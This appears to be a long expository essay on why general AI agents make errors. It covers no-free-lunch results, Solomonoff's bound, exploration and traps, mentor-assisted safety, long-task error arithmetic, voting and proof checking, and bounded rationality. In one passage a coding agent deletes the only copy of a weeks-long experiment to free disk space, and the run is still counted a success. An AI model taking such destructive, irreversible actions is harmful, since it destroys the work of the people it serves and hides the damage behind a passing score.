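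This is good evidence that the uniform average poorly describes the tasks people give AI systems, but weaker evidence about tasks unlike those in existing datasets. The measure of simplicity also depends on the language used, as Sterkenburg points out, so a rule that is simple in one language can be complex in another. Wolpert regards a preference for short programs as one more assumption about which problems are likely, consistent with his theorems.

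*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) accepts that the theorems no longer apply under reasonable assumptions, but argues that any procedure for choosing assumptions itself requires assumptions.

The parties therefore agree on more than their rhetoric suggests. How often a learner errs depends on how well its bias fits its tasks, which the theorems alone can't establish. They don't show that a general agent must err often, or at all, in the actual world. They do explain why a learner can fail when its data fit several rules. An agent that preferred simpler rules would choose "old folders are disposable", the shorter of the two rules, and delete the only copy of "old_runs". A related no-free-lunch result applies to observers who try to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour.

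### Solomonoff's bound

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff described a theoretical predictor that shows how little an agent needs to assume for its error rate to fall towards the minimum. It considers every computable environment that could be producing a sequence of 0s and 1s, and gives each an initial weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for that environment. It updates the weights as digits arrive and predicts the next digit from the weighted average of the environments' predictions. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) presents this method as a "witness to the possibility of general learning", because it assumes that the environment has some structure without assuming a particular kind.

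Let M be the predictor's probability that the next digit is 1, and let μ be the true probability given everything so far. If the true environment is computable and has complexity K, then

Σ E[(M − μ)²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K ≈ 0.35K

The total expected squared error is finite however many predictions there are, so the average per prediction tends to zero. The bound on the total grows in proportion to the environment's complexity.

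The reason is easiest to see when the environment involves no chance. The predictor gives the true sequence a probability of at least 2^(−K), the true environment's initial weight. Whenever it guesses wrong, it has given the actual digit a probability of at most 1/2, so more than K wrong guesses would push the probability of the whole sequence below 2^(−K), which is impossible. If the environment's program is 1,000 bits long, the predictor makes at most 1,000 wrong guesses ever, or at most 0.1% of its first million guesses.

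If the environment does involve chance, the predictor's probabilities approach the true ones, but the Bayes error remains.

Solomonoff's bound doesn't contradict the no-free-lunch theorems. A typical random sequence of a million digits has no program much shorter than a million bits, so a bound of K wrong guesses allows the predictor to be wrong nearly every time. The bound is useful only when the environment is much simpler than the record of what happens in it.

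No computer can run this predictor, since Putnam's construction would otherwise yield a computable sequence on which it was always wrong. The bound also assumes, as the usual measures of regret do, that the agent's choices do not affect what happens next.

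## Exploration, irreversible harm and errors that add up over time

Solomonoff's predictor only observes, whereas an agent that acts learns mostly about the options it tries. A coding agent that always uses the same compression tool will never find out whether another would save more space. It can find out by trying the other tool, but if that tool turns out to be worse, someone who already knew the answer would count the trial as an error.

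### The price of finding out

Suppose an agent must choose a million times between two options. One pays off 50% of the time and the other 60%, but the agent doesn't know which is which, and it sees only the payoff of the option it picked. Statisticians call this a two-armed bandit, after the slot machine. Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, proved that when the number of choices T is large, the expected number of inferior choices is at least about

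ln T / D

where D measures how fast the inferior option's payoffs reveal that it isn't the better one. Here

D = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.0204

so for a million choices the bound is 13.8 / 0.0204, or about 680.

After n tries of the 50% option, about half will have paid off. An option that really paid slightly more than 60% would produce a record that poor with a probability of about e^(−0.0204n). If the agent gave up on such an option, it would choose wrongly on nearly all of its remaining turns, up to a million of them. It therefore has to keep trying the 50% option until that probability falls to about one in a million, which happens at n ≈ 680.

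The count grows without limit, but very slowly. After a billion choices the bound is about 1,015, so the share of inferior choices falls from 0.07% to 0.0001%. Each inferior choice loses a tenth of a payoff on average, so 680 of them lose only 68 payoffs out of an expected 600,000.

The bound applies only to agents that do well whichever option is better. An agent that always picks the right-hand option makes no errors if that is the 60% one, and a million errors if it isn't. Doing well in both cases requires the 680 inferior choices. These need not be errors, given what the agent knew when it made them.

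### Traps

The agent can recover from any of those 680 choices. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes two worlds in which a single wrong action does permanent harm. In one world, action a earns a reward of 1 at every step, while taking action b even once leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In the other world, a and b swap roles.

Suppose an agent must open one of two untested doors, one of which is fatal. If it opens the left door with probability q, it dies with probability q if the left door is fatal and 1 − q if the right door is. At least one of these probabilities is 50% or more. Greater intelligence doesn't help, because everything the agent has seen before choosing is the same in both cases.

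Kosoy calls a state a trap if reaching it makes regret grow at least in proportion to time. Over a million steps, an agent that chooses the wrong door loses a million points, compared with 68 for all the exploring in the bandit problem. Adding a safe option, such as waiting outside for a reward of 0.5 per step, doesn't remove the difficulty. An agent that waited would avoid the trap, but it would fall half a point further behind the best policy at every step.

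Most theory of reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards, assumes that no mistake is permanent, either because the agent can get from any state to any other or because someone periodically resets it to the start. Kosoy points out that algorithms built for sufficiently general worlds under these assumptions eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they learn by trying everything.

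### What an agent can be sure of learning

One response is to use a weaker standard. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) compares an agent only with the best policy from its current position, however it got there. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of a given class, its shortfall goes to zero, and weakly asymptotically optimal if its average shortfall over time does. The weak version allows infinitely many serious errors, as long as they become rare enough.

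They found that even these goals are hard to reach in their class, which contains every deterministic environment that a computer could simulate. No deterministic agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if a computer can calculate how the agent discounts future rewards. Suppose "up" gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" gives 0. An agent that comes to act optimally must at some point stop making long runs of "down". But in another environment, identical until then, a long enough run of "down" leads to a reward of 1 forever. The agent never finds it, and keeps getting at most 0.5 when it could have had at least 0.75.

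Whether an agent can be weakly optimal depends on how far ahead it looks. If it discounts the future at a constant rate, a weakly optimal agent exists, and it explores at random in bursts that become rarer and longer. No deterministic computer program can be weakly optimal in this case. Under some discounting schemes that make an agent increasingly far-sighted as it ages, no deterministic policy is even weakly optimal.

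Agents that explore at random can achieve strong asymptotic optimality. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, point out that such an agent can let its probability of exploring fall to zero and still explore infinitely often. For example, an agent that explores at step t with probability 1/t explores about 14 times on average in the first million steps and only about seven more times in the next 999 million, but it never stops for good. Their own agent explores more when it expects to learn more. It becomes strongly optimal in every computable environment, including those that involve chance, as long as it doesn't keep becoming more far-sighted.

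None of this protects the agent from traps. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that an agent that enters an inescapable "hell" counts as optimal from then on, because every policy does equally badly there.

The guarantee leads the agent towards such places. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove that if an agent is certain to become strongly optimal in every computable environment, then with probability 1 any event will either happen to it or move permanently out of its reach. Such an agent therefore either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so. In the real world, losing that ability would mean losing most other abilities as well.

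The proof relies on the requirement that the agent do well in every computable world. Suppose the agent has tried a reckless course of action a hundred times, always with bad results. In some computable world that has looked exactly like the real one so far, the next try brings maximal reward forever. Because the agent must do well in that world too, it can't stop after a hundred tries, or after any other number. If each try has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 tries is at most 0.7%, and that chance approaches zero as the tries continue.

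The theorem assumes that there is no way to get near-maximal reward forever in the real world, since an agent that found one could stop exploring. This assumption is mild, and even without it, the best-known asymptotically optimal agents explore until they come to ruin. A slightly weaker result holds for weak optimality.

The theorem rules out a guarantee for every computable world, but an agent can be very capable without one. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, so he never learned whether he was missing something, but he also avoided a fall that could have killed him.

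Cohen and colleagues give an example in which an agent is right to stop exploring. A safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. A risky action gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, and the agent starts out thinking it equally likely that this switch will happen or never happen. The agent weights each step's reward at 90% of the previous step's. At the start, trying the risky action once is worth 0.5875 and never trying it is worth 0.5, so the agent should explore. But if it tries at step 100 and gets 0, it becomes 99% sure that the switch will never happen. Another try is then worth at most 0.455, so it should stop. If the switch happens at step 200, choosing the safe action will be an error in hindsight at every later step, even though it is the right choice given the agent's information.

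### Asking for help

An agent doesn't have to learn about every door by opening it. It can treat unfamiliar doors as dangerous, or ask someone who knows.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that plans for the worst case. The agent ranks its theories of the world by probability, keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability reaches β, and picks the policy with the best worst-case result under those theories. For any event that has never happened, there is a theory under which the world is just as it seems, except that this event would end all reward forever. No observation so far can count against that theory, so the agent keeps it if β is close enough to 1. The agent then avoids the event, even though nobody has told it that the event is bad.

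The probability that the agent never causes the event for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is the agent's initial probability for the true theory, and c × w is its initial probability for the version in which the event ends all reward. If w is one in a thousand and c is one in a hundred, a 99% guarantee requires β = 0.9999999.

An agent this pessimistic would rarely try anything new, so it sometimes lets a mentor choose for it. Cohen and Hutter prove that it eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking falls to zero. They assume that the agent's theories include the true world and the mentor's policy, and the agent is safe only from disasters that the mentor doesn't cause. Computing its policy is infeasible unless the set of theories is very simple, and the proof sets no limit on how long the agent might take to match the mentor.

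Kosoy's agent delegates a decision to an advisor whenever it can't establish that its intended action is safe. The advisor must never enter a trap and must have at least a small probability of taking the best action. If the agent plans 10,000 times further ahead, the bound on its total regret grows 1,000-fold, so the bound per step falls. The bound on the number of times it delegates grows only tenfold. However, the proof requires finitely many states and candidate worlds, and an agent outside the laboratory may never see exactly the same situation twice.

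In such open-ended settings, asking for help less and less often can lead to catastrophe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, treat each round's payoff as the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the product of the payoffs is the overall probability of avoiding it. They prove that if the agent's rate of asking falls to zero, its probability of catastrophe approaches 1 in the worst case, even when the mentor would have been perfectly safe.

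In the worst case, situations fall into many small regions, each with its own safe action, and the agent learns nothing about one region by asking about another. Suppose an agent faces a million situations spread evenly over 30,000 regions and asks 1,000 questions. It has to guess in nearly all the regions, so it is wrong almost half the time. In one version of the construction, a wrong guess has on average a 1-in-120,000 chance of causing catastrophe. But the agent makes about 480,000 wrong guesses, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 2%.

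The same paper shows how to avoid this problem under two assumptions. The first is that an action that is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. The second is that the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn, such as one with a finite VC dimension if the situations aren't chosen too adversarially. The agent mostly follows an ordinary learning algorithm, but it asks the mentor for help when it is considering an action it hasn't seen the mentor take in a similar situation. Both its total added risk of catastrophe and its rate of asking then fall to zero.

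With n features describing each situation, the bound on the number of questions over T rounds grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound for a million rounds is about 100,000 questions with one feature and about 720,000 with ten. These are worst-case limits, and real tasks may need far fewer questions, but the theorem alone doesn't justify leaving a coding agent unsupervised.

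*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the result from staying safe to earning high reward. The agent starts with no knowledge and never gets a reset. Its regret is measured against what the mentor would have achieved from the same starting point, so any reward it loses by entering a trap counts in full. Its average regret still goes to zero, as does its rate of asking for help.

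In all these results, the agent relies on someone else's knowledge to make up for what it doesn't know. A mentor who acts can supply more of this knowledge than one who only vetoes because, as Cohen, Catt and Hutter observe, a human may not recognise a complicated sequence of actions as dangerous and yet would never carry it out. Asking doesn't help if nobody knows which action is fatal. It also has drawbacks, which matter for deciding when an alignment target should require it.

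### What a general agent must know

An agent that never asks has to rely on its own picture of what its actions do. Richens and colleagues proved that a general agent in their sense, with a shortfall of at most δ on every goal of up to n steps, must have an accurate one. An observer can work out the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, just by watching which goals the agent pursues, with an error of at most

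√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 100, the estimate is within 7.5 percentage points of the truth.

The method works like a series of bets. Suppose a download succeeds half the time, and the agent can aim for either more than 60 successes in 100 downloads or at most 60. Its first action commits it to one of these goals. If it behaves as though downloads succeed 70% of the time, it will aim for more than 60. That goal has a 1.8% chance of being met, compared with 98.2% for the other. By changing the number 60 and noting where the agent switches goals, the observer can infer the probability that the agent acts on.

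In the same example, a model that is wrong by 20 percentage points about a single download might not matter for that download, but on a goal that depends on 100 of them, the agent nearly always fails when it could nearly always have succeeded. The theorem constrains agents only over long goals, and at n = 1 the formula gives no bound. So an agent with a bad model can do well on short tasks, and its failures will appear when someone gives it longer ones.

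*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise their choices and to worlds they can't fully see. An agent therefore can't avoid needing a model by randomising. For randomising agents, the proof requires δ to be below one half and gives a looser estimate. Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to be good at far fewer goals than the original proof required.

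*World Models in Pieces* questions whether any imperfect agent meets the original condition. It considers deterministic agents whose next action depends only on the goal and the current state. If such an agent isn't optimal, then for any permitted failure rate below 100%, there is a long enough goal on which the agent's failure rate is higher. The paper therefore gives guarantees about particular steps. If the agent does well on goals that depend on a step, its model of that step must be accurate. Many long tasks depend on a few such steps, such as logging in or submitting a form, so an agent can buy the right item from a website even if it is quite wrong about the rest of the site.

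These theorems show that an agent must have an accurate model of its world to do well at every long goal. They don't imply that general agents must err. How an agent could acquire such a model safely is a separate problem. The proofs assume that every state stays reachable, which excludes traps, where learning by trial would be most dangerous.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

Even a good model leaves some chance of error at each step. If an agent has a 99.9% chance of getting each step right, and any error ruins the task, its chance of completing 1,000 steps is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. For 10,000 steps it is about 0.005%. To have a 50% chance of completing 1,000 steps, the agent would need a 99.93% chance of getting each one right.

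This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never recovers from one. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested both assumptions on 2,518 runs of AI agents doing software engineering, operating computers and analysing biological data. In each run, human annotators marked the first step that was wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time.

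Errors came in clusters, with a step 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong after a wrong step than after a right one. At the same overall error rate, clustering leaves more runs free of errors. Suppose the chance of an error is 5% after a right step and 60% after a wrong one, so that about 11% of all steps are wrong. A 30-step run has about a 21% chance of containing no error, compared with 3% if the errors were independent. A high overall error rate can therefore come from a smaller number of runs that went wrong early and stayed wrong. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) describes one way this happens, in which an agent makes an unverified assumption at its second step and builds every later step on it.

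After a first mistake, agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never detected the error. Applying the 30.5% recovery rate to the 1,000-step example raises the chance of success from 37% to about 56%. Recovery depended more on the environment than on the software framework running the agent. Agents writing software often missed their own mistakes but recovered because feedback from the environment exposed them. Agents operating computers tended to notice that something was wrong but remain stuck.

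Some of the worst errors also didn't show up in the scores, because the agent had completed its task. In one run, an agent building a project ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. Weeks of computation were lost, but the run counted as a success because the project was finished.

### Reliable results from unreliable steps

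The 37% figure describes an agent that does each step once and never checks. John von Neumann showed in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956) how a machine can do better with the same parts. If three copies of a part fail independently with probability ε, a majority vote among them is wrong with probability

3ε² − 2ε³

When ε is 0.1%, this is about three in a million, and the chance of 1,000 correct steps rises from 37% to 99.7%.

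The part that counts the votes can fail too. Von Neumann proposed carrying each signal on a bundle of many lines and repeatedly restoring the majority, using unreliable parts for that as well. In the idealised case with independent errors, this works as long as each three-way voter fails less than one time in six. Parts that fail 0.1% of the time then keep the error on each line close to 0.1% however long the computation runs. Without correction, a single yes/no signal passed through 1,000 such parts would be wrong at the end about 43% of the time.

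Meyerson and colleagues applied the idea to language models in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between pegs one disk at a time. With 20 disks it takes at least 1,048,575 moves. The system gave each move to separate model calls and sampled answers until one led by a set number of votes, and it made every move correctly.

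Voting greatly increases the chance of completing all the moves. Suppose a model is right 99% of the time and its wrong answers always agree, which is the worst case for a vote. If the winning answer must be k votes ahead, the vote picks the wrong one with probability of about (1/99)^k. The chance of completing all the moves is then about 34% at k = 3 and about 99% at k = 4, compared with effectively zero without voting.

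But the puzzle suited this method unusually well. The researchers gave the models the strategy, every position had one correct next move under it, and the system could collect votes before acting. Voting also only removes errors that vary between attempts. If every copy of a coding agent assumes that "old" in a folder's name means the folder is disposable, they will all vote to delete "old_runs".

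A proof checker, a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, can catch an error that every copy makes. Hirata's 2026 proof of the no-free-lunch theorem was checked this way. The human or machine writing such a proof can be very unreliable. If half of all attempts at a step are wrong, 20 independent attempts will all fail only about once in a million times, and the result is then a missing proof rather than a false one. The checker can't establish that the formal statement matches what the writer meant. Someone still has to read the statement and the definitions it uses, but the statement is often far shorter than the proof.

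### When errors are cheap to catch

Mistakes are easy to correct when testing the work takes less effort than doing it and the agent can run the test before any harm occurs. Proofs and puzzle moves meet both conditions. So does much of programming, where an agent can run its code on a copy of the system and see what breaks.

For most long tasks, nobody has such a test. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, to find the first mistake in an agent's run. The best of them found it in 27% of software runs and 32% of computer-use runs. The difficulty seems partly due to a lack of training, since a much smaller model trained on the annotated runs did better than all six. When that model chose the best of several attempts at each task, it raised an agent's success rate on a set of terminal tasks from 82% to 90%. But the agent still has to make several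 attempts, which it can do in a test environment but not on a developer's only copy of her data.

An agent may also find an error and still be unable to repair it. In the case studies of *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), restoring an earlier state of the environment fixed problems that written feedback alone did not, because the agent's action had removed something it needed to continue. But when the agent misdiagnosed the problem, the wrong diagnosis stayed in its memory and kept doing harm even after the environment was back in a suitable state.

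In the disk-space case, the easiest protection is a snapshot, a saved copy of the disk that the agent can restore. If the snapshot is stored on another machine, deleting "old_runs" is no longer a trap, because the agent can notice the error and undo it, much like an inferior choice in the bandit problem. A snapshot can't undo a sent message or a completed payment, so the agent has to catch those errors before it acts, using what it already knows or can find out by asking.

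## Limited computation and bounded rationality

An agent may not have time to work out everything that follows from what it knows. A coding agent installing a program may have on its disk every rule about which software packages conflict. Those rules determine whether a working combination exists, but the agent may have to answer before it has tried enough combinations to find out. It can then be wrong despite having all the evidence, and reading more files wouldn't help.

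### The sequence that defeats its predictor

Putnam's diagonal argument shows that for any program that predicts binary digits, there is a sequence it gets wrong at every step. The sequence is built by making each new digit the opposite of the program's prediction. For example, suppose a program guesses whichever digit has been more common so far, and guesses 1 when there is a tie. Its first guess is 1, so the sequence starts with 0. Now 0 is more common, so it guesses 0 and the next digit is 1, which makes another tie. The sequence continues 0, 1, 0, 1 forever, and the program gets every digit wrong even though the pattern is simple.

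Legg points out in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that the program generating such a sequence only needs to be a few lines longer than the predictor it defeats, and that flipping each predicted digit takes almost no extra time. Even a predictor that contained its own code and a full description of Putnam's construction would fail, because it would need to know its guess before making it in order to use the description.

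Randomising helps only a little. A predictor that guesses by tossing a fair coin will be right about half the time. No randomising predictor can be sure of doing noticeably better, because the opposing program can estimate which digit the predictor is less likely to guess and write that one.

Legg uses the argument to show that a predictor able to learn every sequence that programs of up to n bits can generate must be about n bits long. If it were much shorter, a program of under n bits could generate a sequence that defeats it, and that sequence would be among those the predictor was supposed to learn. A simple predictor can still learn some very complex sequences. For example, one that always guesses 0 will be right from some point on about any sequence that ends in an unbroken run of 0s, however complex the beginning.

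Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, presents the result as a conflict between two reasonable demands on a prediction method: it should eventually pick up every computable pattern, and a computer should be able to run it. Solomonoff's ideal predictor meets only the first.

### When the odds are too hard to compute

The diagonal sequence is tailored to one predictor. Other problems are hard for everybody, and ordinary reasoning about probabilities is among them.

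A Bayesian network is a standard way to write down such reasoning. It lists variables, such as "the pump is in danger" and "the light is on", and gives the probability of each one for every combination of values of the variables that directly influence it. With two variables, calculating the probability of danger given the light takes one line. For large networks, Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact calculation is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no method solves all cases of such a problem quickly. If they are right, the worst-case calculation time grows exponentially with the size of the network, as *A combination of exact algorithms for inference on Bayesian belief networks* explains.

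In the package example, suppose there are 100 optional packages, and the agent's network treats each as installed or not with equal probability. Another variable in the network is true if the combination breaks no rule. Its probability is above zero only if some combination works, so anyone who can compute it can tell whether a working combination exists. There are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ combinations, and checking them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

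A rough answer is no easier to get. We can add a switch that is equally likely to be up or down, and an alarm that sounds if the switch is up and the packages break no rule, or if the switch is down and no package is installed. If k combinations of packages work, the probability that the switch is up once the alarm sounds is k/(k + 1). That is 0 if no combination works and at least 50% if any does, so an estimate within 20 percentage points would show whether any combination works. *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference* (Dagum and Luby, 1997) states the general result that even approximate inference from a single observation is NP-hard, provided that the network may contain probabilities arbitrarily close to zero.

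Perfect reasoning is out of reach in mathematics. The laws of probability require that if one statement implies another, the second is at least as probable as the first. Garrabrant and colleagues note that any true claim about a distant digit of pi follows from 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfectly consistent reasoner would have to be as sure of the digit as of the sum, without doing the calculation. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) considers probabilities that give 100% to every theorem of basic arithmetic and add up correctly for statements that exclude each other. No program can compute these probabilities; at best, it can approach them in the limit, and no one knows at any finite step how close the current figure is, or whether it is too high or too low.

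### When to stop thinking

Since no agent can reason perfectly, several theorists have proposed standards that take the limits of thinking into account.

The economist Herbert Simon observed that real decision-makers have limited time and ability to deliberate. He studied what he called satisficing, in which an agent considers options until one reaches a preset "aspiration level" and then takes it. The statistician I. J. Good proposed maximising expected utility after subtracting the utility lost by deliberating.

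Suppose a coding agent needs to free disk space and can think up one plan after another. Each plan would free somewhere between 0 and 100 gigabytes, with every amount equally likely, and working out a plan costs as much as 2 gigabytes are worth. If the best plan so far frees b gigabytes, the next one beats it with probability (100 − b)/100, and by (100 − b)/2 on average when it does. One more round of thinking is therefore worth

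(100 − b)² / 200

gigabytes. This is 4.5 when b is 70, exactly 2 when b is 80, and 0.5 when b is 90. So the agent should stop at the first plan that frees at least 80.

| Aspiration level | Plans considered, on average | Cost of thinking | Space freed | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (take the first plan) | 1 | 2 | 50 | 48 |
| 50 | 2 | 4 | 75 | 71 |
| 80 | 5 | 10 | 90 | 80 |
| 95 | 20 | 40 | 97.5 | 57.5 |

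Here, Simon's aspiration level is the plan value at which the expected benefit of more thinking equals Good's penalty for it. If an agent stops at a plan worth 82, there is an 18% chance that the next plan would have been better. If it would have been, stopping was an error in hindsight but the right choice given what the agent knew and the penalty for thinking. Reducing that penalty a hundredfold raises the aspiration level to 98, and only removing it entirely would raise the level to 100.

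The example leaves out the effort of working out the formula. Deciding how long to think also takes computation, and it can be harder than the original problem. Russell and Subramanian raise this difficulty for Good's proposal in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. They propose looking for the best program, rather than the best action or stretch of deliberation in a given case. An agent is bounded-optimal if no other program its hardware can run would do better, on average, in its environment. A machine can run only finitely many programs, so there is always a best one, and the designer can do the hard thinking in advance.

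They contrast this with a chess program that would always find the right move but might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. One of their examples is an automated mail sorter, and a simplified version with invented numbers shows what the definition means for errors. A letter arrives every second. One program takes a second per letter and sorts 95% correctly. Another takes three seconds and sorts 99% correctly, but it misses two letters out of three, so only 33% of all letters end up in the right place. If these are the only programs the machine can run, the faster one is bounded-optimal, even though it sends one letter in twenty to the wrong place when every address is legible.

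Bounded optimality adds a third standard for judging mistakes, alongside hindsight and the information available. A missorted letter is an error by the first two standards, because the program could have read the address. But if the program is bounded optimal, no other program the machine could run would do better overall, so removing that error would mean accepting losses elsewhere or using a faster machine. To apply this standard, someone has to specify the hardware, the environment and the losses, and Russell and Subramanian could construct provably optimal programs only for a simple class of machines.

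The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths turned the idea into a method for studying people, which they call resource-rational analysis. The researcher works out which mental strategy would make the best use of limited time and computing power, and compares it with what people do. For example, people who estimate a quantity by adjusting a first guess tend to stop too close to where they started. Stopping early can be rational, because each further adjustment takes time and effort. But a researcher who can freely choose how much time and effort to assume can make almost any error look optimal, so these amounts need to be measured separately from the errors they are supposed to explain.

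All these positions treat a simple rule as a concession to limited resources. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer goes further, arguing that simple rules can be more accurate than complex ones when data are scarce. For example, if one download server succeeds 60% of the time and another 70%, an agent that has seen five attempts at each and estimates each rate separately will have an average squared error of 0.045. If it uses one pooled rate for both, the error falls to 0.025, because an estimate from ten attempts varies less than one from five. Separate estimates become more accurate only after more than 45 attempts per server.

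This is the trade-off between approximation error and estimation error from learning theory, and faster hardware doesn't remove it. Simple rules can beat complex ones that have to learn everything from the sample. But an agent with accurate prior knowledge of how much servers differ, and time to use it, would do at least as well as either rule on average, so the trade-off doesn't show that ignoring information is ideal.

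### Betting on unproved mathematics

Bounded optimality sets a standard for an agent's actions. Garrabrant and colleagues propose a standard, based on betting, for an agent's beliefs about facts it could work out but hasn't yet.

"Logical Induction" treats the agent's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement costs its current probability in dollars and pays $1 if the statement is true. Meanwhile, a slow process publishes proofs. Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day. A trader can buy one share a day, and once the proof is published, each further share brings a sure profit of 50 cents. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its profits grow without limit, as they do here. A logical inductor is a market that no trader can exploit if the time the trader needs to compute each day's trades grows at most polynomially with the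 number of days.

The paper gives an algorithm that achieves this. Each day it combines the trades of a growing list of traders, each with a budget, and finds prices at which the combined trades can gain almost nothing. The prices converge over time to fully consistent values. If a list of theorems is easy to write down but hard to prove, the market eventually prices each theorem near $1 long before its proof appears. If nobody can predict the distant digits of pi efficiently, the market eventually gives "this digit is a 7" a probability of about 10%.

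A version of the diagonal argument applies here to a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. A trader who bought below that price and sold above it would profit against any market, so the definition requires traders to adjust their orders gradually as prices change. The price then settles near 50 cents, and the market, like the coin-tossing predictor, is uncertain but not always wrong.

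The guarantee concerns only the long run. A trader may still win a large finite sum, and the market would still be a logical inductor if someone replaced its prices on the first million days with nonsense. No program can calculate how long to wait before the price of a provable statement stays near $1. Such a program could be used to decide whether any given statement has a proof, by searching for the proof while watching for a price that is too low after the deadline. One of the two would always turn up, but no program can decide provability in general. "Logical Induction" calls its algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm shows that an agent can reason sensibly about what it hasn't worked out, but it sets no limit on the errors such an agent makes by a given day.

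### Accurate, trusted and as able as a human

An agent that may abstain could hope to avoid false answers altogether. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that this has a cost, using three definitions:

- A system is accurate if every answer it gives is correct, though it may say "don't know".
- A group of people trusts the system if they assume that it is accurate.
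- The system reasons at human level if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, it has some chance of solving that problem too.

No system can have all three properties. In the simplest version of the proof, the system judges whether programs eventually stop and always answers in finite time. A program G queries the system about whether G itself stops. If the system answers yes, G runs forever. Otherwise G stops at once. A yes would be false, so an accurate system never gives one, and G therefore stops. Anyone who trusts the system to be accurate can follow this argument and conclude that G stops, but the system can't give that answer.

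The theorem also has a version with a time limit. For any number of steps T, there is a program that provably doesn't stop within T steps. The proof is short for people who trust the system, but the system itself must answer "don't know" unless it runs for nearly T steps. Even if stated probabilities only have to be within 25 percentage points of the truth, a system that always finishes must always abstain on some program that stops with a probability of at least 99%. Similar results hold for other properties of programs, including whether they ever do something harmful.

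The human's advantage is narrow because it depends on an assumption about the system that the system can't safely use itself. If the assumption is false, the human's proof fails. A program could also consult the human and do the opposite, in which case the human couldn't answer. Panigrahy and Sharan say they aren't arguing that human reasoning is superior. A new system could handle G, but it would have its own version of G that it couldn't handle.

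The theorem doesn't show that errors are unavoidable, because an accurate system can stay accurate by declining to answer. Such a system falls short of "human level" only because the definition requires it to match humans on every problem, so one abstention is enough to fail. Like the no-free-lunch theorems, the result depends mainly on an unusually strong sense of "general".

Floridi (2025), in *A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope*, suspects that a broader law holds. He defines a system's certainty C as 1 minus its error probability on its worst input, and its scope S as the Kolmogorov complexity of its inputs plus that of its outputs. He conjectures that for some constant k, every sufficiently expressive AI system satisfies

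C × S ≤ k

Floridi suggests that a pocket calculator can be infallible because it does so little, while a system that accepts any text or photograph would have to be fallible. He treats this as an open question, but if forced to choose, he would expect it to turn out to be an empirical regularity rather than a theorem.

The formula works poorly in simple cases. A table of correct answers to arbitrary questions is never wrong about them, and its scope by this measure grows with its length. The scope of a long enough table therefore exceeds any k, unless the table doesn't count as "sufficiently expressive". The measure also gives the widest domain, "all possible texts", a small scope, because that domain takes only a few words to describe. The intuition behind the conjecture may still be right, but the conjecture needs a better measure of breadth.

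### Worst cases and ordinary ones

The main objection to all these impossibility results is that they describe the worst case. Package managers find working combinations for real software every day, even though the general problem is intractable. An agent will encounter its own diagonal sequence only if something in its environment can run a copy of it, which the weather, for example, can't do. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that their result describes the worst case and that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They reply that limits are still worth knowing, and that general-purpose systems may well face questions about themselves. An attacker with a copy of an agent can also search for inputs on which the agent fails.

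The difficulty of inference in a Bayesian network can depend heavily on the kind of network and on what the agent needs to compute. Some classes of network allow much faster exact methods. According to Abdelbar, Hedetniemi and Hedetniemi, in *Complexity of approximating MAPs for belief networks with bounded probabilities*, Dagum and Luby also showed that approximation becomes efficient when every probability in the network stays a fixed distance above zero. Such a network can't contain rules without exceptions, which the package puzzle relied on. But Abdelbar and colleagues prove that finding the single most probable explanation of the evidence remains NP-hard even in these networks. An agent may also not need to calculate probabilities. Princeton LIPS's *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* notes that for some distributions, drawing typical examples is easy although calculating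 their probabilities is believed to be hard.

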